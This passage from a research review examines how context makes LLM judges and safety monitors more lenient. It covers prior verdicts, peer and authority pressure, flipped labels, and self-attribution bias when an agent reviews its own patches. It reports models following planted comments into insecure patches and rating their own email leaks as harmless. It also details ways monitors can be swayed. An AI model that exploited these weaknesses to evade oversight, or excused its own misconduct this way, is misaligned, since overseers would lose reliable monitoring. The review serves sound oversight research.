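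Other results suggest that surrounding text can affect even models trained as guards. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), adding harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests changed an average of 11% of verdicts across five models, three of them guards. Of those changes, 72% were from right to wrong, so the models missed more harmful requests. Adding a single passage produced most of the effect. Harmless context can therefore make a monitor more lenient too, so an experimenter who adds bad transcripts and sees fewer flags can't assume that the bad behavior in them was the cause.

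*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test in Southeast Asian languages, comes closer to testing a bad context. Guard models were more likely to call a response harmful when the request before it was harmful, whether or not the response itself was. They flagged more in this context, but the context was one harmful request in the same exchange, which is better evidence about the response than misbehavior by unrelated agents would be.

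## What happens after a run of flagged items: two experiments from 2026

If training fixes a judge's verdicts on flagrant acts but not on borderline ones, the borderline verdicts could move in either direction. After a run of flags, a judge should flag less if it contrasts each item with earlier ones or tries to balance its verdicts, and more if it learns a base rate or copies its earlier verdicts. Two experiments from 2026 put earlier verdicts into a judge's context and measured the next one. In the larger experiment, Temkit concluded that judges drift toward their earlier verdicts. The other found that judges became more lenient after a completed audit, and that one judge became even more lenient if the audit had reported an error. These findings may not conflict, because Temkit's published scores can be read in two opposite ways.

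### Sixty-three items, judged after up to fifty others

Temkit asked models whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. A "no" to any of these corresponds to a flag. Each domain had seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline test items. Twelve models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged each item in a clean conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. With ten repetitions per condition, the experiment used 84,088 model calls.

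Temkit built the histories from a separate pool of clear cases and gave each case its correct answer, so the models didn't produce the earlier answers. A mostly-"no" history was therefore a run of bad items that the judge had apparently caught, like the history of a monitor that has worked well so far. But bad items and "no" answers always came together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading bad items from the effect of having rejected them.

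The measure is a bias score:

bias score = share of target answers after the history − share of target answers in a clean conversation

The target answer is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after a mostly-"no" or evenly split history. So after a lopsided history, a positive score should mean the judge moved toward its earlier answers, and a negative score should mean it moved away from them.

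The shift was small on average, with a mean score of −0.054. Temkit also reports Cohen's d, which is the mean score divided by the standard deviation of the scores and is unrelated to the d' of signal detection. Cohen's d was −0.17 overall, −0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.17 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The shift was about twice as large in code review as in the other two domains.

The shift was larger where the model was unsure. Temkit measured uncertainty by the entropy of the ten answers in a clean conversation,

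H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of "yes" answers. H is 0 when all ten answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Cohen's d was −0.15 for items with unanimous answers and −0.36 for the most uncertain ones. This is a better test than the labels "clear" and "borderline", because the models gave unanimous answers to most of the items that Temkit had considered borderline.

Clearly bad items barely moved, with a mean score of +0.005. The models already unanimously answered "no" on nearly all of them, so there was little room for more "no" answers but plenty for fewer. The history didn't make these judges pass flagrant cases, whatever its effect on borderline verdicts.

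The shift also didn't grow between 5 and 50 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a judge that gradually learns a base rate. The monitor from an earlier section started with an estimate of 2%, weighted as if it came from fifty items. If 90% of the items it then saw were bad, its estimate would rise to 10% after five items and 46% after fifty, so it should keep getting stricter. A judge would make nearly all of its adjustment in the first five items only if its starting estimate carried very little weight.

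### Which way the verdicts moved

The mean scores were −0.113 after mostly-"no" histories, −0.101 after evenly split ones and +0.053 after mostly-"yes" ones. Temkit describes this as judges drifting toward the history, more strongly when it is mostly "no", and drifting toward "no" even when it is evenly split. But by the formula, a score of −0.113 after a mostly-"no" history means "no" became less common. The table shows what each interpretation implies for the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

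| History | Published score | Change in "yes" by the formula | Change in "yes" by Temkit's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 | −11.3 |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 | −10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 | +5.3 |

If the formula is right, every kind of history made the judges more lenient, and a history of flags had the largest effect. "Yes" was then 6 points more common after mostly-"no" histories than after mostly-"yes" ones, a contrast effect. If the description is right, "yes" was about 17 points less common after mostly-"no" histories, an assimilation effect. The description would be correct if the scores always recorded the change in "yes" answers, whatever the history.

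The gap is wider for borderline items. A regression in the appendix implies scores of about −0.21 after mostly-"no" histories, −0.16 after evenly split ones and +0.04 after mostly-"yes" ones. So compared with a history of approvals, a history of flags made the judges either 17 points more likely or 25 points less likely to pass a borderline item.

The raw counts that Temkit prints favor the formula. They cover five borderline comments, one of which calls an idea the dumbest the writer had ever heard. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected all five in all ten clean trials. After ten earlier answers that were mostly "no", it approved all five in every trial, explaining, for example, that the comment expressed an opinion without breaking any guidelines. The published score for each comment is −1.00, exactly what the formula gives, and Temkit acknowledges that the model moved away from its history in these cases.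 However, these five shifted the most of all the borderline comments, and a comment that the model always rejects can only move toward approval.

A second piece of evidence comes from token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. On the code items, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "Yes" a probability of 0.13 in a clean conversation. The probability rose with every history Temkit tried, whether the earlier answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The formula predicts a rise in both cases, while the description predicts a fall after mostly "no" histories.

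Temkit also tested this model on the same items at lower sampling temperatures, which make its answers less random. After ten mostly-"no" turns, the score was −0.281 at temperatures of both 0.3 and 0.7. For that to be a drop in "yes", the clean rate of "yes" would have to be at least 28%. But the average probability of "yes" was 0.13 at the normal temperature, and lowering the temperature to 0.3 could raise the rate to about 18% at most, treating the choice as one between two words. The rate of "no" could easily have dropped by 28 points. The scores for this model must therefore follow the formula, unless the first word is a poor guide to the full answer.

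Other parts of the paper fit the description better than the formula. Temkit calls Qwen3-4B a contrarian because its mean score was positive, but under the formula a positive score means conforming. Temkit also corrected the program that extracts answers from the models' replies, and reports that the old version understated the effect because it found too many "no" answers in clean conversations. Under the formula, those extra "no" answers would have exaggerated a later fall in "no" answers.

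A check on the 7% of replies with no readable answer raises a similar puzzle. Temkit filled in the target answer for unreadable replies in clean conversations and the opposite answer for those that followed a history. By the formula, this can only lower the scores, but the reported d rose from −0.17 to −0.025. Either the scores have the opposite sign to the formula's, or the description of this check swaps its two cases.

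Temkit's interpretation also changed. A summary Temkit released with the data describes assimilation regardless of an item's true answer. The later paper distinguishes two patterns, with scores of about +0.05 when the history matched the item's true answer and −0.12 when it didn't. Under the scoring formula, both patterns could come from a single tendency to answer "yes" more often after any history, whether mostly "yes" or mostly "no", on the two thirds of test items whose coded answer is "yes". Those items would score positive after mostly-"yes" histories, which match their coded answer, and negative after mostly-"no" histories, which don't.

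The evidence suggests that GPT-4.1 Nano becomes more lenient after a history of flags. For the other eleven models, the direction depends on whether the published averages follow the formula, which the paper doesn't make clear. Counting the "yes" answers after each kind of history in the released data would settle this, because Temkit recorded the history and the extracted answer for every reply.

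### The small effect of adding more flags

Under either interpretation, raising the share of flags in the context from 50% to 90% changed verdicts by only about one percentage point on average. The average score changed by 0.012 between the evenly split history and the mostly-"no" one, and by about 0.05 on borderline items. Most of the difference between the histories arose between 10% and 50% flags, where "yes" verdicts either rose by about 5 percentage points or fell by about 15, depending on the interpretation.

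For a monitor in a mostly bad context, much of the change may already have happened by the time half of the items are bad. Both masking and a learned base rate that starts low predict that the first bad items have the largest effect. The rank comparison in range-frequency theory predicts that each added bad item has the same effect, which fits these averages less well.

It also weakens another of Temkit's conclusions. In a test with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, 5 of 50 earlier turns were biased toward "no", either at the start, at the end or spread throughout. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively, close to the −0.39 for a fully biased history of 50 turns. Temkit concludes that five biased turns are enough wherever they occur. But the other 45 turns were evenly split, and evenly split histories had almost the full effect in the main experiment, so the five biased turns may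 have contributed very little.

### One audit and repair before the next audit

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) used a much shorter history and stricter controls. The judges looked for errors in step-by-step solutions to math problems from ProcessBench, a public collection in which people marked the first wrong step, if any. The main measure was the false alarm rate on solutions people marked as entirely correct.

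A completed episode about a different problem preceded the test item in the context. In that episode, the model had audited a solution and then corrected it on request. Each model generated its own 50 episodes in advance, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri reused them unchanged. The request that followed the episode was identical, character for character, in every condition, so any difference in the verdicts had to come from what preceded it.

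The most important control replaced a previous audit with a filler of the same word count, in which the model restated a math problem in its own words. This separates the effect of a previous audit from the effect of any previous exchange. The filler made no detectable difference on two of the three models, and it raised false alarms by 1.6 points on Qwen3.6-27B.

The audit and repair left fewer false alarms than the filler did for all three models under all five wordings of the request. Across these 15 combinations, the false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 9 to 25%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri sampled each verdict eight times because a single answer would often not show a small shift in a model's tendency to flag.

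An explicit instruction could have less effect than one earlier audit and repair. Telling Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that errors were very rare and that reviewers were criticized more for false alarms than for misses lowered its false alarms by 1.8 points, which might be chance. The audit and repair lowered them by 3.6 points.

This result alone doesn't show what happens after a flag, because 86 to 88% of the two Qwen models' earlier audits had ended with the verdict "correct". Those models may have just repeated a verdict of no error, or concluded from one sound solution that errors were rare. Ministral-3-14B, by contrast, had reported an error in 33 of its 50 episodes, although all 50 solutions were correct.

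### After an episode that reported an error

Mazaheri and Mazaheri made a second set of episodes from solutions that contained an error, to test the effect of a flag. If judges drift toward their earlier verdicts, these episodes should increase the false alarm rate. The table gives the change in that rate, in percentage points, for the main wording of the request. The number in brackets is how many of the five wordings showed a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

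| Comparison | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and repair, compared with filler | −4.0 (5) | −3.6 (5) | −8.8 (5) |
| Episode on a faulty solution, compared with one on a sound solution | −0.5 (0) | −3.8 (1) | −5.6 (5) |
| The same comparison with no repair in either episode | −0.4 (0) | −3.3 (1) | −9.0 (5) |
| Faulty solution repaired, compared with the audit only restated | −1.5 (4) | −2.8 (4) | +0.2 (0) |

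Under every wording, Ministral flagged fewer correct solutions after an episode on a faulty solution than after one on a sound solution. The difference remained when the model restated its earlier audit instead of fixing anything, so the repair didn't cause it. This comparison is the closest to a monitor that has flagged something and moves on to the next item.

Ministral showed a similar pattern in its ordinary episodes. Its false alarm rate fell by 10.3 points after episodes in which it had reported an error and rose by 0.8 points after those in which it hadn't, a change well within chance. All the solutions in these episodes were correct, so real errors don't explain the difference. But the model chose which solutions to flag, and those may have differed from the rest in other ways.

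The evidence is weak for the other two models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed a reliable difference under only one wording. Qwen3.6-27B showed none, but its episodes were a poor test because it still declared the solution correct at the end of 37 of its 50 "repairs" of faulty solutions. Producing the repair itself mattered more for these two, so the leniency may have different causes in different models.

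Mazaheri and Mazaheri conclude that drift toward earlier verdicts can't explain the Ministral result, but they don't rule out that the models learned something about the base rate. Faulty and sound solutions differ in content and often in difficulty, as well as in the verdicts they get. To separate the effects of these differences, experimenters would have to show the same solution with opposite verdicts. That would mean forcing one of the verdicts, so the episode would no longer be the model's own work.

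The simplest version of base-rate learning explains the Qwen results well, since a single solution judged correct could lower the expected rate of errors. It explains the Ministral results poorly, because a faulty solution should raise that rate and lead to more flags, not fewer. A more elaborate version could still work if the model inferred from a glaring earlier error that errors in this set are easy to see. It might then treat a solution without an obvious error as more likely to be sound, and flag it less. But the model would then be learning what errors look like rather than how common they are, and in practice that would be difficult to distinguish from contrast.

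### Fewer false alarms and slightly more misses

A second set of 929 solutions with real errors let Mazaheri and Mazaheri measure misses too. Applying the formulas for d' and c to their published rates gives the following, with the figure for no earlier exchange first in each cell and the figure after an audit and repair second:

| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
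| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 9.2% → 9.5% | 2.2 → 2.3 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 9.9% → 11.5% | 2.0 → 2.1 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 3.1% → 4.3% | 1.4 → 1.4 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

All three models were strongly biased toward flagging, and the episode reduced that bias without eliminating it. The criterion (c) rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the change remained significant after correction for multiple tests in 13 of them. No change in d', which measures discrimination, was significant after correction. Discrimination may still have changed, because random error in d' is twice as large as in c, so a change has to be twice as large to be detected. Most of the estimated changes in d' were small improvements.

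Greater leniency helps if the flags it removes were mistaken. One of the researchers checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 to be plainly wrong. In one of these, Ministral's output called a calculation of the lemons from five trees correct but still flagged the step as inconsistent. Eight were defensible on a strict reading of the solution, and one probably identified a real error that the human annotators had missed. None of the defensible flags were among the 21 for arithmetic or algebra, the types that accounted for 97% of Ministral's reduction. The lost flags were therefore mostly wrong, although this rests on one person's reading of one model's output.

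With reasoning turned on, the two Qwen models' false alarm rates started at about 6%, compared with 18.5% and 23.2% without it. The episode still lowered these rates by 1.3 and 1.1 percentage points relative to the filler, a proportional reduction about as large as without reasoning. The criterion rose again and d' didn't change. But balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and one minus the false alarm rate, no longer improved detectably. A judge that makes few false alarms has less to gain from becoming more lenient, and a monitor that must catch rare sabotage might easily do worse.

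The leniency isn't universal either. Before the main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri screened five models by rewording the instructions and by telling them to be very lenient or very strict. They dropped two of Google's Gemma models that hardly reacted, but still published their results. After an audit and repair, false alarms rose by 1.6 points for Gemma-4-31B (95% interval 0.5 to 2.8) and by a negligible 0.4 for Gemma-4-26B. The screen favored models that are easily swayed, though not lenient ones in particular, because a model could also pass by becoming stricter. The 15 out of 15 result applies only to the models that passed.

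### Whether the two experiments disagree

Mazaheri and Mazaheri present their Ministral result as contradicting Temkit's. It does contradict Temkit's result as described, but by Temkit's formula the two experiments agree. In both, earlier verdicts made the next one more lenient, and earlier flags did so more than earlier approvals. The two experiments would also agree with the serial contrast that Li and Ding found in batches of research proposals and with most of the grades in Chen and colleagues' search engine experiment.

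The two experiments would agree only loosely. Temkit's judges became more lenient even after a mostly-"yes" history, as the Qwen models did after approving a solution, but Ministral showed no change after its approvals. Each experiment also has at least one model that moved the other way. But the experiments agree about bad items under either interpretation. Temkit's judges kept rejecting clearly bad items, and misses in the table above rose by less than two points. Nearly all the change was on good or borderline items.

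If Temkit's description is right, differences between the two histories could explain the opposite results. One had many short questions with one-word answers, while the other had a single detailed audit followed by a repair. The experiments also used different models.

A third experiment suggests that verdicts and facts in the context have opposite effects, so the outcome would depend on which is stronger. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models approve or deny refund, warranty and similar claims under written policies. They chose 65 close calls and showed each one next to three past cases, which were near-copies with a few facts changed so that the policy called for either approval or denial. They varied the decisions recorded for the past cases separately from the facts. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved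 the new request. It approved 51.5% when shown no past cases.

| Facts of the three past cases | Recorded as approved | No decision shown | Recorded as denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Call for denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

Changing only the recorded decisions in the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by an average of 39 points, an effect called assimilation. Changing the facts had the opposite effect, called contrast. When the past cases showed no decision, the model approved more requests if those cases were weak claims than if they were strong ones. For example, when the past cases were stays with no water at all, the model denied a refund to a guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes, calling this a minor inconvenience.

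In Temkit's histories, every bad item was followed by the correct "no". The matching figures in this table are 32.1% after correctly denied cases and 40.0% after correctly approved ones. The two effects mostly cancel, leaving a small drift toward the history.

Results would probably differ for other models. Yao and colleagues found the contrast with facts in all six Claude and GPT models they tested, at 13 to 41 points depending on the model and the set of past cases. But only the small and middle Claude models and the smallest GPT model followed recorded decisions. They detected no such pull in Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest of each family. If the two effects roughly add up, the smaller models should change little after a history of correctly flagged items, while the largest should become clearly more lenient. An average over twelve models, like Temkit's, could hide such differences.

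These past cases were near-copies of the request, which probably made both effects larger. When the past cases were copied from a different request under the same policy, the recorded decisions affected DeepSeek much less. Earlier verdicts also seem to have a strong effect when they concern the item being judged. Duricic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, attached an earlier score to texts as background information, and the ratings of seven of eight models shifted toward it. In a second task that used categories instead of scores, attaching a wrong label changed 10% of correct judgments to that label.

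Xie and Alanwar's batch results also suggest that earlier verdicts influence later ones. When they reordered an item's neighbors but kept the item in place, 4% of decisions changed if the item came first, compared with 10 to 12% at later positions. Only later items have other verdicts before them, so the difference suggests that batch order affects decisions largely through the verdicts already written, although the first position may be more stable for other reasons.

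### How close this comes to a context full of misbehavior

One earlier audit is a very small history, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri didn't test whether a second or tenth episode would add to the effect of the first. The short history may not matter much if Temkit's plateau is real, since 5 turns had the same effect as 50. But Temkit didn't test fewer than five turns, so nobody knows how much of the shift a single turn produces.

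The kind of badness also differs. Whether a proof step is wrong is a matter of fact, but misconduct comes in degrees, so contrast can affect judgments of it more. Temkit's borderline comments and code are closer to misconduct in this respect, and the shifts were larger for them.

When a monitor judges one agent's steps, earlier misconduct is evidence about the later ones. In both experiments, the earlier items were unrelated to the one being judged, so neither tests whether contrast would outweigh that evidence.

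The history in each experiment also contained verdicts on the earlier work, though sometimes these were false alarms, as in most of Ministral's episodes. The bad steps in a long transcript, however, may have no verdicts attached. Of the experiments described here, only the cases without recorded decisions in the study by Yao and colleagues resemble that situation. In those cases, all six Claude and GPT models were more lenient next to the worse cases.

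## Whether the context presents the bad behavior as accepted

A transcript can show how others reacted to the bad acts in it. A user may thank an agent for deleting the failing tests, or another agent may write that everyone does it. If an agent reviews its own session, the bad acts appear as its own work. The table lists each view's prediction for the monitor's next verdict on a borderline act.

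| How the earlier bad acts appear | Contrast | Label priors | Fixed standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without comment | Fewer flags | No change, because there is no label to copy | No change |
| Approved by a user or colleagues | Fewer flags, by the same amount as without comment | Fewer flags | No change |
| As the monitor's own work | Fewer flags, by the same amount as without comment | No change, unless having done something counts as approving it | No change |

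Contrast depends on how bad the acts are, and approval and authorship don't change that. So if an experimenter keeps the acts the same and flags become rarer once somebody approves of the acts, contrast can't be the reason.

### Approval from a user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the views people express in its context. In an early test, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that models often abandoned a correct answer to a factual question when the user asked whether they were sure. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) recounts this finding and two later ones. Models agree more often when users state their view at the outset than when they object afterwards, and more often with a belief stated in the first person than with one attributed to somebody else. The second of these later findings is mildly reassuring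 for monitors, because a user who expresses approval in a transcript is usually talking to the agent, not the monitor.

Jain and colleagues tested how a long shared history affects a model's replies. They collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students, then had five models answer ten requests for personal advice. Each request came from a Reddit post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong, and each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault, which is much like a monitor failing to flag bad behavior.

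Without any conversation history, the models missed the fault in 30 to 73% of replies. Adding a student's actual conversations raised this rate by 25 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. A short profile of the student, with an instruction to personalize the reply, raised it more for most models, including by 45 points for Gemini and 33 for Claude. Neither addition significantly changed the rate for GPT 5.1.

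Some of the increase has nothing to do with the user, since unrelated ChatGPT-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised the rate by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. The students' conversations also contained no approval of the conduct in question. The poster was in the wrong in every scenario, so the test can't show whether the models became more lenient toward everyone or worse at telling good conduct from bad.

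### Endorsements from readers and colleagues

Explicit approval has a more consistent effect. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, studied three evaluators that return a choice or a score instead of writing text. The evaluators picked the funnier of two jokes, the more helpful of two replies or the better of two summaries. One text appeared under a claim that 80% of previous readers had preferred it, and the other under a claim that 20% had. The instructions were to judge only the texts.

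All three evaluators favored the endorsed text on all three tasks, picking a text 4 to 28 percentage points more often when it had the favorable claim than when its rival did. Perplexity Decider changed its pick in 40% of joke pairs when the claims were swapped, but in fewer than 0.1% when an identical request was repeated. When the evaluators scored single texts, their scores were higher by 1 to 19% of the scale if they were told that an earlier automated judge had given the text a top score rather than a bottom one.

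It is unclear how much of this carries over to misconduct. If most readers laughed at a joke, it probably is funny, so an evaluator that ignored its instructions was at least using relevant information. Approval is less relevant to judging a data leak, because the leak is just as harmful when many people approve of it.

Hu and Qu (2026) tested something closer to monitoring in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters judged whether texts were safe, first alone and then after a message in which six invented colleagues either gave a verdict or abstained. When a model judged a text safe after the colleagues abstained, it switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time if they said "unsafe" instead. When it judged a text unsafe after they abstained, it switched to "safe" only 17% of the time if they said "safe" instead.

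On average, approval by colleagues therefore looks much less dangerous than accusation, but the two figures come from different mixtures of items and models. Qwen2.5-7B readily followed its colleagues whether they approved or accused, while Qwen2.5-32B was little affected by either.

A single senior colleague could sway a model more than six ordinary ones. Hu and Qu took harmful items that a model had correctly judged unsafe and added a statement from a claimed senior authority that the item was safe. This overturned 99% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts, 76% of Llama-3.1-8B's and about a third of those from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B did not change any of their verdicts. Six ordinary colleagues had moved Llama toward "safe" in at most 18% of cases, a limit inferred from the reported gap between shifts toward "safe" and shifts toward "unsafe".

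One result seems to conflict with the view that models with firm standards are less likely to change their verdicts. After six colleagues called harmless items unsafe, the models switched to "unsafe" on 86% of the items they had rated 0 out of 10 for severity, compared with 65% of those they had rated above zero. If a low severity rating reflects confidence that an item is harmless, the models should have changed those verdicts less often. But small models' ratings may not be a good measure of confidence, and this test covered only pressure to flag.

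Judges don't always follow their peers, either. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the truthfulness of the same answers with and without a discussion in which six people supported the correct answer, a wrong one or both. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the people were right and lower ones when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no pattern.

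A judge that deferred to the group would probably resemble Mistral. The answering models mostly didn't endorse the group's claim, even when the whole group was wrong, so a deferential judge would usually have seen an answer that disagreed with the group and marked it down. The four judges that marked such answers up may instead have done so because the answers compared well with the group's. This is a guess, because Guerra and colleagues didn't separate answers that agreed with the group from those that disagreed.

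The opinions in the last three experiments were about the item being judged or a discussion of the same question. When the context is full of accepted misbehavior, people have approved of *earlier* acts, and the monitor has to judge a new one. Research on flipped labels is closer to this situation.

### Examples that call bad things good

In a flipped-label experiment, a model reads several examples with the wrong labels, such as hostile reviews labeled "positive" and friendly ones labeled "negative", and is then asked to label a new item. If it follows the examples, its answer is wrong by ordinary standards.

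Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that large models could follow examples with flipped labels but small ones couldn't. The flipped examples lowered GPT-3 models' accuracy to chance but not below it, so they canceled the models' prior knowledge without replacing it. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also argues that small models can't reverse what label words mean, and cites work in which models had trouble doing so even with hundreds of examples.

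The newest replication is by Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave Qwen3 base models of four sizes twelve examples, on tasks such as telling sentences about animals from sentences about food. Each prompt appeared once with the ordinary labels and once with the two labels exchanged. They measured a margin, the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the model found the label that fit the examples than the other label. This let them split the model's preference in two:

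part that follows the examples = (ordinary margin + exchanged margin) / 2

part that follows the words' meaning = (ordinary margin − exchanged margin) / 2

| Model size | Ordinary margin | Exchanged margin | Follows the examples | Follows the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
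| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two parts cancel. The largest model gives the exchanged label nearly three times the probability of the ordinary one after only twelve examples. Both parts grow with model size, but the pull of the examples grows faster. Gao and Gao trace some of this to attention heads that suppress the words' usual meaning. The combined effect of these heads rose with model size, as did the margin in favor of the exchanged label.

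If this trend continues into much larger models, a more capable monitor would more easily learn from its context that a bad act is acceptable. The effect of later training is less clear. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakened the ability to follow flipped labels, which would help keep a monitor's standard fixed. But in Gao and Gao's test of an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, both parts became about 2.5 times as large and their ratio stayed the same.

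The case closest to misconduct is in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), which relabeled "hate" as "non-hate" in the examples and scored models on whether they adopted the new label. All the models scored higher with such examples, and transformers' scores rose the most, but a higher score doesn't mean that a model completely reversed its labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) suggests that reversal is slow, since a model needed many more examples to flip sentiment labels than to take on a persona.

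Flipped labels are also an odd way to represent accepted misbehavior. They call good things bad as well as bad things good, so the model has to learn to swap the labels. In a workplace that accepts everything, every act would be labeled fine. A monitor could then pass the next bad act by repeating the most common label, which is the majority-label bias described in an earlier section, without learning which acts people accept. A better test would label one kind of violation acceptable and another unacceptable.

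### The monitor's own work

Companies often let a coding agent review its own changes, because a follow-up question is easy to add. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the agent's verdict. They had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same action in three positions: in a new conversation where the user presented it, in a follow-up turn after the assistant had produced it, and in the same turn as the action.

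In one task, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness, and the software's tests showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated the patches in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it gave the ratings in a follow-up turn and 0.89 when it gave them in the same turn as the patches. Its ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so it became worse at telling them apart as well as more generous. Most of the context effects in earlier sections changed only the criterion, which is how readily the monitor flags something.

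The harm was clearer in safety tests. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that steered models toward insecure patches, and kept only the cases where the model had complied. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it was presented as the model's own work. In a simulation with confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had sent the email itself. Shifts that large in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect on the bias.

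Telling the model who had written the patch barely changed its ratings. In a fresh conversation, average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, named another model or gave no author. In the coding tasks, placing a patch in the model's earlier output wasn't enough to cause the bias either, since Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the work itself and the conversation showed it doing so, although pre-written actions also caused some bias in the computer-use scenarios.

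This null result counts against simple deference to an author, since the claim should have swayed a monitor that trusted its own judgment. It also limits how much label priors can explain, because nobody had labeled the patches.

The result matters for mostly bad contexts when an agent reviews its own long session, because every earlier misstep is in its own turns. Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges and had models rate the action itself. Their experiments don't show whether having thirty-nine of its own shortcuts in context would make a model more lenient toward the fortieth. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested how a model judges a new item after earlier work of its own, but that work was an audit and repair, not misconduct.

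### Deference and permission

A monitor that grows lenient after someone approves of an act may be deferring to that person's opinion, or it may have concluded that the rules in that setting allow the act. It can reach the second conclusion even if nobody expresses an opinion, by inferring permission from how often the act occurs.

Suppose agents copy customer records to a shared folder and the policy doesn't mention it. Before reading any transcripts, the monitor gives a 10% chance that the company permits this, a 5% chance that it is forbidden but widespread, and an 85% chance that it is forbidden and rare. It then reads forty transcripts in which nearly every agent does it. That all but rules out the last possibility, and if the other two predict the transcripts equally well,

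chance that it is permitted = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 67%

If the monitor started with a 10% chance of widespread cheating, it should end at 50%. Another four hundred transcripts would not change this figure, because permission and widespread cheating predict the same transcripts. A monitor that overlooked the possibility of widespread cheating would become almost certain that the behavior was permitted. This mistake is worst when the agents are copies of one model, because they will tend to take the same shortcuts.

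Experimenters could tell the two explanations apart by changing what surrounds the approved acts:

| Situation | A monitor that defers | A monitor that infers permission |
|---|---|---|
| The approver has no say over the rules | Fewer flags | Little change |
| The dispute is about a fact, such as whether a cited paper exists | Fewer flags | No change |
| The acts are common and nobody comments on them | No change | Fewer flags |
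| The policy expressly forbids the act | Fewer flags | No change |

A contrast effect would also make a monitor flag common bad acts less often when nobody objects to them. Testing the monitor on a different, equally serious offense would distinguish a contrast effect from inferred permission. If the context treats copying records as normal, a monitor that inferred permission to copy them should still flag deleting logs, whereas a contrast effect would make both offenses look milder.

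The existing experiments only partly fit this table. A senior colleague's opinion doesn't change whether a text is harmful, so the cases in Hu and Qu's study where an authority's opinion overturned a model's verdict look like deference. In those cases, the models' probability of answering "safe" rose steeply but their confidence in whichever answer they gave changed much less, which Hu and Qu consider consistent with compliance. But a model might also assume that a senior reviewer knows more, and so treat the reviewer's opinion as evidence. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) varies a source's authority separately from its accuracy for this reason, and finds that human experts influence models more than other language models do. The recorded decisions in Yao and colleagues' study fit both explanations, because a company's past refunds are partly opinions about those claims and partly evidence of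 its practice.

Models' moral verdicts change with the circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option broke a rule such as "do not kill". They then spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with members of the chooser's family. Nearly all the models became more likely to favor breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and a survey of 132 people found shifts in the same direction.

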